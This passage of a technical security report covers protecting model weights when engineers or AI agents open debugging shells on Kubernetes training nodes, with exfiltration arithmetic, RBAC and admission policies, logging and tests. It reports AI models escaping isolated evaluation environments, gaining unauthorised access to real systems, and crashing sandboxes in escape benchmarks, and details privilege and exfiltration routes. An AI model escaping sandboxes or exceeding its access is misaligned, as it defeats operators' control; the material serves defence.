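Virtual machines have also had flaws. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports a flaw in the host's networking code, with a severity of 9.3, that let a virtual machine read about 32 bytes of host memory with each packet it sent. The researcher demonstrated this on the live service of the cloud company Vercel, but took control of a host only in the lab. Linux developers have published a fix, and nobody had reported a real attack by mid-October. In June, Antipov (2026), in *Арендовал виртуалку*, reported another Linux flaw that allowed access from a virtual machine to its host and had gone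 unnoticed for two years.

An attacker may not need to break the virtual machine. Vercel points out that an AI agent can escape through a single overlooked network path. According to OpenAI, its models escaped an isolated evaluation environment in July 2026 through a flaw in a shared software-package service and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

### AI and the time available for patching

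AI systems helped find several of these flaws. The security company DepthFirst says its model dfs-large1 found the Unix socket flaw, working with a test system that people operated. A researcher at OpenAI independently reported the same flaw. Yibelo writes in *PwnEscape* that people directed the research, GPT-5.6 Sol was the main reasoning engine, and the first lead came within three days. If two groups can find the same flaw at about the same time, an operator can't assume that an unpublished flaw is unknown to attackers.

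AI systems can also exploit known flaws. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, gave models a shell inside a container, usually as root, and told them to escape. Each of the 18 tasks contained a known weakness, such as a careless setting or an unpatched kernel. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, succeeded in 56% of its attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once in five attempts. Part of the improvement may come from a larger token budget, because Mythos Preview could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, compared with 2.5 million for Opus 4.5. Many attempts with the smaller budget cost about $1.

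Marchand and colleagues planted the weaknesses and didn't monitor the containers as a defender would, so their results don't measure the risk on a patched and closely watched node. But an operator should expect a capable agent to escape through a known, unpatched flaw or from a privileged container. Even a failed attempt could stop the training job on a production node by crashing the kernel. In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, the sandbox had stopped responding, typically because the model had crashed it.

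Fixes can be slow to reach operators. On 27 May 2026, Docker reported that Ubuntu still had no kernel fix for Copy Fail, although Debian and Red Hat did. Linux developers published a fix for the Unix socket flaw on 6 August. DepthFirst released an exploit for Ubuntu 26.04 on 22 September, 47 days later, and Ubuntu still hadn't shipped the fix the next day. Attackers can read a fix as soon as it enters Linux's public code, and a capable model can help them work out the flaw from it.

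Patching accelerator nodes is also disruptive. A new kernel normally requires a reboot, and a new GPU driver requires the operator to stop every program that uses the GPUs. Either update interrupts an entire synchronous job. The toolkit and runC are easier to update because existing containers can usually keep running while new ones, including debug containers, use the fixed version.

To fix a kernel flaw, the operator can patch spare nodes and move the job to them from its next checkpoint, or apply a live patch if the Linux distribution supplies one. Until a node is patched, it is sensible to refuse new debug shells on it and rely on a fixed-function helper.

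## If a shell can read the weights, can it carry them out?

A shell that can read the weights can usually carry them out, unless the operator has set egress controls, which limit where data can go and how fast. To remove a 2 TB checkpoint, for example, the shell has to send it over the network or through the debugging session itself, which takes years if the channel is slow enough. Egress controls matter most for kubectl exec sessions in the trainer's container, because an operator can rarely keep those sessions from reading the checkpoints.

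### How long a copy takes

The transfer time is the size of the copy divided by the speed of the channel. A link of 10 gigabits per second, which is modest for an accelerator node, can transfer the 2 TB of weights in a trillion-parameter model in about 27 minutes. At 1 megabyte per second the same copy takes 23 days, and at 10 kilobytes per second it takes over six years.

| What leaves | Size | At 10 gigabits per second | At 1 MB per second | At 10 kB per second |
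|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights, two bytes per parameter | 2 TB | 27 minutes | 23 days | 6.3 years |
| Serving copy, one byte per parameter | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| Copy at half a byte per parameter | 500 GB | 7 minutes | 6 days | 1.6 years |
| One node's slice in a 1,024-GPU job | 16 GB | 13 seconds | 4.4 hours | 19 days |
| Full weights through 128 sessions, each at this speed | 2 TB | 13 seconds, if the site's own link could carry it | 4.3 hours | 18 days |

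Ordinary compression doesn't change these figures much. Trained weights contain little repetition, so lossless compression typically shrinks them by a third at best. Rounding each number to fewer bits shrinks them far more. At half a byte per parameter, the model is a quarter of its original size and usually still works, though somewhat less well. Operators often make rounded copies themselves for serving, so a thief may find one already there. A thief can also leave out the training state, so a very large checkpoint doesn't take proportionally longer to steal.

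Stealing part of a model is usually less useful. The slice on one training node won't run without the rest, although it may reveal something about the architecture. But if a company has adapted an openly available model, an attacker needs only the company's changes, because the rest is already public. Those changes may fit in a file of about 1 GB, which takes 28 hours to copy out at 10 kB per second.

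A thief can also copy the weights a piece at a time. A saved checkpoint doesn't change, so pieces copied in different weeks still fit together. Pieces copied from the memory of a running training job fit less well, because every training step alters the weights.

Running several sessions at once has the largest effect. An engineer or AI agent that can open a shell on all 128 nodes of the example job can copy out the whole model in 18 days, or the half-byte copy in under five, even if each session is limited to 10 kB per second, a rate that looks very safe for one session. The operator therefore needs to limit the total rate across all sessions.

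### Choosing a limit

A limit on speed only buys time, so the right number depends on how soon somebody would notice the theft:

highest safe total speed = size of the smallest useful copy ÷ longest time a theft could go unnoticed

Suppose the smallest useful copy of the weights is 500 GB and the operator is confident of noticing a theft within 30 days. All outgoing channels together must then stay below about 190 kB per second. If a theft might go unnoticed for a year, the limit falls to 16 kB per second.

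Operators probably tend to be too optimistic about detection. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors obtained a key to Anthropic's models and used them outside their assigned work. The access had been open for several weeks when an outside tip alerted Anthropic, which then contained the problem within 90 minutes. The key only let the contractors use the models, and nobody took any weights, but copying out 2 TB at 1 MB per second would take about as long as the access was open.

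Capping the total amount of data sent out also helps. At 1 MB per second, a session that stays open can send out 86 GB a day. If each engineer may take out only 100 MB a day, one person would need 20,000 days to remove the full weights, however fast the connection.

None of this protects small secrets. A training script or a description of the architecture gets through the slowest of these channels in seconds or minutes. In a later report, RAND contrasts weights, which a company can keep in one place, with the techniques behind them, which are spread across code, documents and people's heads. Storage credentials are also tiny, and somebody who carries one out could use it from another computer to download a checkpoint at full speed. To prevent this, the operator can have the storage service refuse requests from outside the cluster's private network.

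### The pod's network

Operators usually deny all outgoing connections first, then permit the few the job needs. A debug container shares the pod's network address, so it can normally reach every destination the trainer can.

A low speed limit on the pod itself would slow training, because trainers exchange huge amounts of data at every step and write checkpoints of several terabytes. The limit belongs at a boundary around the whole cluster and its storage. Every machine that can receive the weights at high speed has to be inside that boundary. Otherwise somebody could copy a checkpoint to an ordinary office server on the same internal network and send it out from there.

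A list of permitted addresses can also allow more than it appears to. Cloud storage services often use the same addresses for all their customers, so a rule that lets the trainer reach its own storage may also let a shell reach another customer's storage. The operator can prevent this with a private connection to the storage service and a policy that accepts only the organisation's own storage accounts.

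Configuration mistakes are another problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had reached the internet because another company's evaluation environment was misconfigured.

### The session's own channel

An operator can cut off the pod's network completely and still leave a way out, because the debugging session doesn't use that network. The text that appears on an engineer's screen travels from the container to the kubelet, from there to the Kubernetes API server, and on to the engineer's computer. Kubernetes network policies don't apply to this path. Three functions use it:

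- Terminal output can carry any file that the shell can read. Representing binary data as printable text makes it only about a third larger.
- File copying with kubectl cp works by running an archiving program through exec. It has no permission of its own, so anyone who may use exec may also copy files if the container includes that program.
- Port forwarding connects a port on the engineer's computer to one in the pod and carries data in both directions. It has a separate permission, which a debugging role can leave out.

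Kubernetes has no built-in limit on how much data a session may return, so the operator has to send all sessions through a gateway. This is a server between the engineers and the API server that counts the bytes and slows or closes the connection when a session exceeds its limit. The gateway must be the engineers' only route to the API server, or they can bypass the limit.

A low output limit needn't hinder interactive debugging much. An 80 by 24 terminal holds about 2 kB of text, so 10 kB per second is enough to refill it five times a second. A stack trace arrives in a moment, but a 100 MB log would take nearly three hours, and a profiler's trace could take longer. The operator can provide a separate export for these larger files, in which a program strips the file down or a second person checks it before it leaves. Without a separate export, engineers will ask for exceptions to the limit,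 and the exceptions are likely to become permanent.

An AI agent needs more care because it can use its full allowance day and night, and everything its commands print goes to wherever the model runs. If the model runs outside the cluster, the agent's conversation with it is another outgoing channel and should count towards the total.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

Both companies have described protections of this kind, though neither has published a speed limit. OpenAI's June 2024 post *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes AccessManager, a service that manages staff access to internal resources. The service uses GPT-4 to suggest a suitably narrow role, and people review the suggestion. Grants can be set to expire, and some roles require approval from several people.

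According to Swipe Insight's *OpenAI Unveils Security Architecture for Frontier AI Model Training*, access to the weights requires such approval, the weights are kept in storage with private network links, and outgoing traffic may go only to predefined targets. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* adds that OpenAI keeps its detection methods secret.

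Expiring grants suit debugging, but on Kubernetes they don't always end access on time. The API server checks a person's permission when a session opens and normally doesn't check again, so a shell opened before the grant expires can stay open afterward unless the gateway closes the connection.

OpenAI tightened its controls after its models broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes stronger isolation for workloads that run code written by models. The company redesigned its network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service isn't enough to reach the internet or another internal network. It also removed some shared services and reduced standing privileges, the permissions that people and programs hold all the time. A significant number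 of workloads for its Astra models were still paused at publication because they hadn't moved to the new environments.

The same post gives a rare figure for reaction time. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying behaviour by a model. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. In that hour, a 10-gigabit link could carry the example model out twice, while a channel of 1 MB per second would let out 3.6 GB, or less than 0.2% of the model. So even fast monitoring needs a limit on transfer speed. The post doesn't mention one, and the monitoring it describes covers models at work, not engineers in debugging sessions.

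Anthropic has been more explicit about transfer speed. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) covers the measures the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard, a set of safeguards for models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction. They include limits on the bandwidth leaving the environments that hold weights. Anthropic explains that these limits use the large size of the weights to the defender's advantage. Unusual traffic can trigger a block, and a low enough limit would make it very hard to finish a theft before somebody notices.

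In May 2025 these limits were "preliminary", and Anthropic expected to reach that low level only over time. Setting limits had already helped by forcing it to find out which data was leaving its systems and why. Anthropic also said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

Anthropic's other main control is two-party authorisation. An employee who needs access to weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. This makes a stolen account much less useful, but the second person doesn't necessarily watch what happens after approving access. If someone deceives the approver, the bandwidth limit is the control that still works once the session is open.

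Outsiders will find it difficult to judge how far either company has got since then. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* leaves out some details to avoid revealing too much to attackers about the company's current protections. That is reasonable, but it means nobody outside can do the arithmetic above with the company's real numbers.

### RAND's levels and the SL5 draft

Many discussions of weight security use the five levels that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined in RAND's 2024 report. Each level is based on the attackers it should be able to stop. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, level 3 organised criminals and insiders, and level 5, or SL5, the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

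The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security specialists, has begun to turn the top level into concrete requirements. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), came out in March. The draft adds to an existing US government catalogue of security controls and covers only measures that take years to prepare. Staff of several AI companies contributed, but the draft doesn't bind those companies.

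Its central idea is the weight enclave, an isolated network inside a single building that contains every system with direct access to the protected weights. The enclave sits inside the wider company network, which has no connection to the outside. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave, so an attacker who controls all the software inside can't raise the limit. Data too large to send within that limit has to leave on encrypted physical media. At least two people must authorise operations on the weights, including one with the highest of the draft's five personnel clearances.

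Thiergart and colleagues haven't yet chosen a speed for the limit and want companies to set it according to the size of the model and the attackers they expect. The method also requires the model to be much larger than the results that have to leave the enclave. A busy public service may not meet that condition. If it produces a million tokens a second at roughly four bytes each, its normal output is 4 MB per second, enough to carry 2 TB in under six days. They suggest reducing this traffic, for instance by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave.

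#### An improvised debug image

Adding a debugging image of the engineer's choice to a running pod would break several of the draft's rules for weight enclaves. Only authorised software may run there, and it must first be tested and cryptographically signed, but an image assembled during an incident hasn't been tested or signed.

Signing the image in advance doesn't fully solve the problem, because a shell or a Python interpreter runs whatever the user types. The draft bans "interactive coding environments" from enclaves without defining the term or mentioning debugging shells, but a general-purpose shell would almost certainly break its rule that "all code must complete testing and signing before enclave deployment". A helper that returns only stack traces could comply, since its code is fixed and its output is small.

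Engineers would have to investigate unfamiliar faults differently. They could try to reproduce the fault with a less sensitive model outside the enclave, where the draft allows quick experiments, or write a new diagnostic program and have it tested and signed while the job waits. Both options are slow, and a fault that appears only at full scale may not show up in a smaller copy. A company that adopts these rules will therefore want its diagnostic programs signed before a large job begins.

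The draft also calls for accelerators that block the host computer from reading their memory, even when somebody has root on the host. With such chips, a debugger on the node couldn't copy weights from GPU memory. Thiergart and colleagues note that current products don't fully meet this requirement. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on security features of the host's processor for part of this protection.

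### The dispute over insiders

On 14 May 2025, about a week before it announced the ASL-3 measures, Anthropic narrowed the list of people those measures were supposed to stop. Previously, the only insiders the standard excluded from that list were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new version excluded all "sophisticated insiders", which a footnote defined as people who have lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

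An engineer with a debugging shell on a production accelerator node fits that definition. Anthropic's bandwidth limits and two-party authorisation apply to this engineer, but the company did not promise that they would be enough.

The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons. ASL-3 addresses the danger of large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and Anthropic considered a jailbreak more likely than theft to cause that. Few employees could steal a model, so Anthropic judged that they added little to the risk. For models that can speed up AI research, it worried more about sabotage by the models themselves than about stolen weights.

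Critics objected to the timing and the vague boundary. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage. In a post on the forum LessWrong later that year, Habryka argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in their data centres, and a team at one of them with an executive's backing could get physical access to the servers and extract the weights.

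Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, replied that ASL-3 protections cover all the company's cloud environments. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, replied that the May change had put this scenario out of scope, because cloud provider staff with authorised access also count as insiders. He considered such a theft unlikely and was mainly concerned with terrorists acting alone or in small groups. Habryka thought hardly anyone outside the company would read "insider" so broadly. Karnofsky disagreed, but was unsure why the footnote referred to access to systems rather than to the weights, and promised to push for clearer wording.

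The participants did not settle the argument about physical access. One pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that its own staff can't read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in the design. Habryka doubted that the design would stop a skilled team with unlimited access to the hardware.

According to another comment in the same discussion, criminal groups often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company can hardly be well protected against them if the exception leaves many technical staff's access out of scope. This seems right, and it is a strong reason to design a debugging shell as if its user were hostile. Two-party authorisation answers part of the objection, since a thief with one stolen account still needs a second person to agree.

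The latest version of Anthropic's policy, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It no longer contains the ASL-3 standard or the footnote, so it doesn't settle who counts as an insider. Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. For AI that could automate research, it recommends that the whole industry be able to withstand malicious insiders with the highest levels of access, including a company's chief executive, but says it can't commit to this alone.

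It plans to keep central logs of all its own critical development work and have AI search them for signs of trouble, including suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. Such logs should make it easier to notice a misused debugging session. Whether anyone notices in time depends on the connection speed, since a 10-gigabit link needs only 27 minutes to copy the weights out.

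## How are the limits enforced, and how can one check that they hold?

A Kubernetes cluster enforces limits on debugging in its API server. Authorisation determines whether a person may make a certain kind of request, and admission control then checks what the request contains. The engineer's choice of debugging profile can't replace either stage. When the Kubernetes developers designed custom profiles, they expected some users to request volumes they had no right to, and assumed that the API server would refuse. But if the pod already has the volume, the API server refuses only if an admission rule forbids the request.

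### Who may ask for a shell

Most clusters authorise requests with role-based access control (RBAC). A role lists the actions, or verbs, that its holders may perform on each kind of object. Some operations on a pod, such as exec, have separate entries called subresources. Roles can only add permissions, so an operator who wants to keep engineers from using exec has to leave it out of every role they hold.

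The table suggests permissions for engineers who debug pods that hold weights.

| Permission | What it allows | Grant it? |
|---|---|---|
| patch on pods/ephemeralcontainers | Adding a debug container | Yes, with an admission rule |
| create on pods/attach | Connecting to a container's main program | Yes; most trainers accept no terminal input |
| create on pods/exec | Starting a new command in any of the pod's containers | No |
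| create on pods, jobs and similar objects | Copying the trainer's pod, or opening a node debug pod | No |
| Any verb on nodes/proxy | Running commands in every container on a node | No |
| create on nodes/checkpoint | Saving a running container's memory to the node's disk | No |
| patch on namespaces | Relaxing a namespace's security level | No |

Kubernetes (2026) publishes a sample role for on-call engineers that grants exec and port forwarding, with ephemeral containers as an option. This is reasonable for an ordinary web service, but exec on a trainer's pod gives access to the checkpoints. Removing exec from the sample doesn't produce a working role for debug containers, because the sample doesn't grant permission to attach and allows only the update verb on ephemeral containers, whereas kubectl normally sends a patch.

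*Manage ephemeral containers in a namespace*, an entry in the RBAC Atlas catalogue of risky permissions, rates this permission as high risk because it lets the holder run code inside running pods. The rating is fair for a cluster with no admission rule for debug containers.

An operator can limit an RBAC role to one namespace or to named pods, but not to one container in a pod. An admission rule can be more precise, because an exec request includes the container's name and the starting command. Neither RBAC nor admission control can restrict what a user types once a shell is open.

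Roles that look read-only can also be dangerous. kubectl can run its sessions over WebSocket, which opens every connection with a request that looks like a read. *When Is Read Only Not Read Only* (raesene, 2024) explains that a user with only the get verb on pods/exec could therefore run commands. Many administrators wouldn't have noticed, because older versions of kubectl defaulted to a different protocol, over which such a user was refused. According to *KEP-4006*, the API server has also required the create verb since Kubernetes 1.35. Operators can turn this check off until version 1.38 makes it permanent.

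#### Pod creation and node debugging

Permission to create pods gives access to more than the checkpoint storage. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* states that it also implicitly gives access to the namespace's Secrets and to the permissions of every service account there. The guide recommends treating boundaries within a namespace as weak. Pods that hold weights should therefore run in a namespace where engineers can't create workloads directly and a job system creates them from reviewed descriptions.

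RBAC has no separate permission for node debugging, so an engineer who can't create pods in the trainer's namespace may still be able to create one in a forgotten test namespace and place it on the trainer's node. To prevent this, the operator can enforce at least the baseline security standard in every namespace where engineers may create pods, and reserve a separate namespace for administrators who need node access.

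#### Permissions that bypass the API server's checks

Monitoring programs often have permission to use nodes/proxy, which gives them access to most of the kubelet's interface. Kubernetes describes this as "effectively a node-level superuser capability", and the get verb alone is enough to run commands. Narrower permissions for monitoring became stable in version 1.36, but the kubelet still accepts the old one, so upgrading doesn't remove the risk. The operator has to find each grant of nodes/proxy and replace it, including those that came with installed software. Tenable's *5.1.10 Minimize access to the proxy sub-resource of nodes* includes this among its checks for assessors.

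Requests sent directly to the kubelet also bypass admission control and the normal audit log. According to Aqua Security, they may leave only a record of the permission check. The company suggests putting a firewall in front of the kubelet so users must go through the API server, which logs their requests.

A few other permissions let their holders gain more access, such as permission to impersonate other users, issue service account tokens, or bind roles they don't have. The debugging role should include none of these. Engineers also shouldn't belong to the system:masters group, whose members bypass all RBAC checks.

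### What the Pod Security Standards forbid

Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* defines three levels of restriction. The privileged level allows everything. The table compares the main rules of the other two.

| Setting | Baseline | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged mode, host namespaces, host directories | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Capabilities | May add only 13 listed ones, which exclude SYS_PTRACE and SYS_ADMIN | Must drop all; may add back only NET_BIND_SERVICE |
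| User | Any, including root | Non-root |
| Gaining privilege by starting a program | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Seccomp | May have no profile, but can't request Unconfined | Must have RuntimeDefault or Localhost |
| AppArmor | Can't turn it off | Can't turn it off |
| SELinux | Only listed types; any category numbers | Only listed types; any category numbers |
| Volumes | Any except host directories | Listed types, including persistent storage and Secrets |

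Neither level is enough to protect the weights. A debug container can comply with the restricted level while running under the trainer's user ID and mounting the trainer's checkpoints. The baseline level also permits DAC_OVERRIDE, SETUID and SETGID, which a root shell could use to reach the trainer's files. The levels mainly protect the host from its containers. Kubernetes' *KEP-2579* (2021), the design for the built-in controller that enforces them, explicitly excludes from its goals both attacks beyond the boundary between container and host and rules about images.

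The operator chooses a level by labelling the namespace. A namespace without a label defaults to privileged. When someone adds an ephemeral container, the controller checks the whole pod, including the trainer, against the level. It doesn't check exec, attach or port forwarding.

The whole-pod check is a problem for training jobs because many use the host's network or the IPC_LOCK capability to reach fast network cards, and baseline forbids both. The operator then has to leave the trainer's namespace at privileged or exempt its pods, and in both cases the controller doesn't restrict debug containers there either. The Kubernetes project defines no level between privileged and baseline because it considers such needs too specific to each application. For these jobs, the operator needs a custom rule that checks the debug container separately.

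If an operator tightens a namespace's level during a job, a trainer that doesn't meet the new level keeps running, but nobody can add a debug container to its pod. A dry run of the label change warns about such pods beforehand, though it checks at most 3,000 pods. Exemptions can let debug containers bypass the limits. If the operator exempts NVIDIA's runtime class to accommodate a monitoring agent, for example, the controller also doesn't check debug containers in any trainer pod that uses that class.

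### Admission rules that overlook debug containers

Custom rules sometimes check a pod's ordinary containers but miss its ephemeral ones. The first version of the feature didn't let ephemeral containers set privileges, so some admission controllers didn't need to inspect them. When the Kubernetes developers lifted that restriction, they warned that such controllers might no longer prevent privilege escalation. They made the change anyway because they couldn't find out how many controllers were affected and thought an early change would do less damage than a late one.

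The warning proved accurate. Laine, an engineer at Xenit, examined three policy tools around the release of Kubernetes 1.23. Gatekeeper's standard rule library didn't check ephemeral containers, Kyverno could check them only from version 1.5.3, and Kubernetes' old built-in PodSecurityPolicy never could. Kubernetes' own image-checking plugin had a similar gap. Zhang (2023), in *[Security Advisory] CVE-2023-2727*, announced that users could run forbidden images through ephemeral containers, and that patched versions were available.

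Users had also disagreed about what the rules should be. Some wanted Kubernetes to forbid custom privileges for ephemeral containers, because a debugger could otherwise have more power than the pod it joined. Others wanted ephemeral containers to have more privileges than ordinary ones, since people start them to investigate problems. Kubernetes left the decision to each cluster's administrators, and a default installation allows everything.

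A general-purpose shell running beside a trainer should have fewer privileges than the trainer, while a reviewed program that only returns stack traces can reasonably have more. Kubernetes' advice to apply the same policy to ephemeral containers as to regular ones is too weak here, because it would let a debug container share the trainer's identity.

### A policy for one debug container

The following rule accepts only one kind of debug container. It uses ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, a feature that evaluates short expressions inside the API server.

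```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: trainer-debug-containers
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["UPDATE"]
      resources: ["pods/ephemeralcontainers"]
  validations:
  - message: "Use the approved debug container"
    expression: >-
      object.spec.ephemeralContainers.all(c,
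        c.image in ["registry.example/debug@sha256:<digest>"] &&
        c.securityContext.runAsUser == 20000 &&
        c.securityContext.runAsGroup == 20000 &&
        c.securityContext.allowPrivilegeEscalation == false &&
        c.securityContext.capabilities.drop.exists(d, d == "ALL") &&
        !has(c.securityContext.capabilities.add) &&
        c.securityContext.seccompProfile.type == "Localhost" &&
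        c.securityContext.seccompProfile.localhostProfile == "debug.json" &&
        (!has(c.volumeMounts) ||
          c.volumeMounts.all(m, m.name == "debug-logs")) &&
        !has(c.volumeDevices) && !has(c.env) && !has(c.envFrom))
```

The digest is a fingerprint of the image's contents, so it prevents somebody from replacing the image without changing its name, which a tag such as "latest" would allow. The trainer must run under a user and group other than 20000. The volume rule permits only a small volume for logs. This keeps out checkpoints and the service account token, which Kubernetes delivers as a volume. The ban on environment variables keeps out Secrets and requests for GPUs.

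If a request omits a required field, the expression produces an error and `failurePolicy: Fail` causes the request to be rejected. The rule doesn't mention privileged mode because Kubernetes already rejects a privileged container that forbids privilege escalation. In a namespace that can't enforce baseline, the operator should add conditions that stop the container from turning off AppArmor or changing its SELinux label.

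The policy has no effect until the operator creates a binding, a second object that specifies where the policy applies and that requests that violate it should be refused. Engineers also need a custom debugging profile with values that match the policy, because this kind of policy checks requests but doesn't correct them.

The rule checks every ephemeral container in the pod, including those that have exited. If the operator replaces an approved image and removes its digest from the list, pods that have already run a debugger from that image can't get another. The old digest should stay on the list until those pods are gone, unless the operator rewrites the rule to check only newly added containers.

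Someone with enough permission could delete the policy. Kubernetes' *KEP-5793* addresses this with rules that the API server loads from its own disk before it handles any requests and that nobody can change through the API. In an example from Kubernetes, such a rule protects other admission policies from being modified or deleted. According to Kubernetes' *feature gates*, the feature has been in beta and on by default since version 1.37.

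#### What the pod has to supply

A request for an ephemeral container can't change anything else in the pod. The job's template, and a separate admission rule for new pods, therefore have to take care of the following:

- The trainer needs a fixed non-root user and group, neither of them 20000. Any extra groups that the pod sets shouldn't be able to read checkpoints.
- The pod must declare the debug-logs volume in advance. Volume names are arbitrary, so the rule for new pods should also check that this volume contains only logs.
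- The pod should turn off automatic mounting of the service account token. If the trainer needs a token, the template can mount one in the trainer's container alone.
- The pod shouldn't use the host's process namespace.
- A user namespace or a sandbox such as gVisor also has to be part of the pod from the start.

### What the logs record

The Kubernetes API server keeps an audit log of requests only if the operator supplies an audit policy. Elastic's *Kubernetes API Server Proxying Request to Kubelet* advises investigators to check the user's name, source address, client program and request path. The path for an exec session includes the starting command, but a debug container's image and privileges are in the request body, which the API server records only at a more detailed logging level, so the operator should select that level for pods/ephemeralcontainers.

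The audit log shows that somebody started a shell, but not what they typed in it. To see that, the operator needs a gateway that records the session. The Kubernetes documentation recommends one that gives engineers temporary access, permits only approved actions and keeps its own log beside the audit log. Even a full recording may show that an engineer ran a script without showing what the script did. A program on the node that logs every new process can capture some of that, though it misses code that someone types into a running Python interpreter. Recordings can contain credentials or training data, so few people should be able to read them.

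Some containers can run without passing admission control. The kubelet can start pods from files on the node's disk, and according to Kubernetes, such a pod runs even if it fails admission. Anyone who can write to the directory that holds these files, or use the container runtime's socket, can start such a container. Regularly comparing the containers on each node with the API server's list can reveal them.

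According to the Kubernetes project, a dropped connection normally ends a shell started with kubectl exec, but not one in an ephemeral container. The expiry of short-lived credentials, such as the 30-minute ones in the project's example, doesn't end that shell either. The approved image should therefore start the shell through a program that ends it after a fixed time, and the admission rule should prevent engineers from replacing that program.

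### Emergency access

The restricted shell won't be enough for every fault. If the operator hasn't planned for this, somebody will probably hand out administrator access during an incident, and Kubernetes warns that "temporary exceptions have a way of becoming routine". Suppose an engineer needs to attach a debugger to a stuck trainer because neither the logs nor the stack-trace helper explains the fault. A workable procedure has five steps:

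1. The engineer requests access to one pod and explains what the existing evidence fails to show.
2. A second person who isn't working on the incident approves the request. A broker, the program that hands out temporary permissions, can approve ordinary debug sessions automatically, but this one exposes the trainer's memory and needs a human decision. An AI agent may draft the request but shouldn't approve it.
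3. The broker lets the engineer act as a special emergency user for 30 minutes. The audit log records both names.
4. A separate admission policy allows the emergency user to add one stronger debug container. It runs as root so that its only capability, SYS_PTRACE, takes effect, and its seccomp profile permits tracing.
5. When the time is up, the broker withdraws the permission, and the gateway and the container's own time limit end the session.

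The emergency user is needed where the namespace enforces the baseline policy, which forbids SYS_PTRACE. The Pod Security controller can exempt a named user but not a group, and the operator has to configure the exemption beforehand. Relaxing the namespace's label instead would weaken the rules for everyone.

Afterwards, someone other than the engineer should compare the recording with the request, check how much data left the cluster, and replace any credentials the session could have read. The emergency container's entry stays in the pod, so both the baseline check and the policy above will refuse ordinary debug containers in that pod. The team should replace the pod when the job next restarts. The team should also check whether the helper could supply the missing information next time, since that would remove one reason for emergency access.

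In case the broker itself fails, the operator can keep an administrator credential offline that takes two people to retrieve and triggers an alarm whenever it is used. The credential shouldn't belong to the system:masters group, because removing role bindings doesn't revoke that group's privileges.

### Tests on a dummy job

An assessor can check these controls by running a job with the real pod template, node software and roles, but with random numbers in place of the real weights and a credential for an otherwise empty storage account. The assessor should use an ordinary engineer's account and try one forbidden setting at a time, because a request that breaks several rules can be refused even if only one of those rules is enforced. Repeating each failed read with an identity that should succeed also helps, since a mistyped path produces an error too.

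Laine points out that a security audit is valuable only while the cluster stays on the same Kubernetes version. The tests should therefore run again after every upgrade, and after changes to the kernel, container runtime or GPU software.

| Test | Expected result | What a wrong result reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the API server whether the engineer may use exec, create pods or use nodes/proxy | No to all three | Another role or group grants the permission |
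| Add the approved debug container | It starts and lists the trainer's processes | A missing seccomp file, a runtime without targeting, or a pod that violates its namespace's level |
| Request a privileged debug container | The API server refuses | The policy ignores ephemeral containers or has no binding |
| Request an unapproved image, the trainer's user ID, SYS_PTRACE, no seccomp profile and the checkpoint volume, one at a time | The API server refuses each | The policy doesn't check that field |
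| Copy the trainer's pod, then open a node debug pod with host access, trying every namespace the engineer can use | The API server refuses both everywhere | Permission to create pods, or a namespace without a security level |
| Try exec on the trainer with a role that has only the get verb | The API server refuses | A version before 1.35, or the newer check is off |
| Try to relax the namespace's label and delete the policy | The API server refuses both | The engineer can change the rules |
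| Inspect the shell's own user ID, capabilities and seccomp status | User 20000, no capabilities, filter active | Another admission rule or the runtime changed the settings |
| Open the trainer's files through /proc, then try to attach | Both fail | Shared user and group IDs, an extra capability, or a seccomp profile that is too loose |
| Look for dummy weights in mounted volumes and shared memory | None that the shell can read | A mislabelled volume or loose file permissions |
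| Look for a service account token and ask the cloud metadata service for a credential | Neither is available | Automatic token mounting, or an open metadata service |
| List GPU device files | None | The runtime accepts GPU requests from environment variables |
| Connect to the trainer's debug ports and to the kubelet | Each refuses or requires a credential | An open endpoint, or a kubelet that allows anonymous access |
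| Send a large dummy file over the network, then through the terminal | The network blocks it; the gateway slows or closes the session | A gap in egress control, or a route around the gateway |
| Disconnect with a background process running and wait for the time limit | The shell and the process both end | No time limit, or one that ends only the shell |
| Look up the session in the logs | The audit log has the user, image and privileges; the gateway has the typed commands | Too little detail in the audit policy, or no recording |
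| Compare the containers on the node with the API server's list | They match | Somebody started a container outside Kubernetes' checks |
| Request emergency access without a second person, then with one, and let it expire | Refusal, then access, then no permission and no open shell | Engineers can approve themselves, or expiry affects only new connections |
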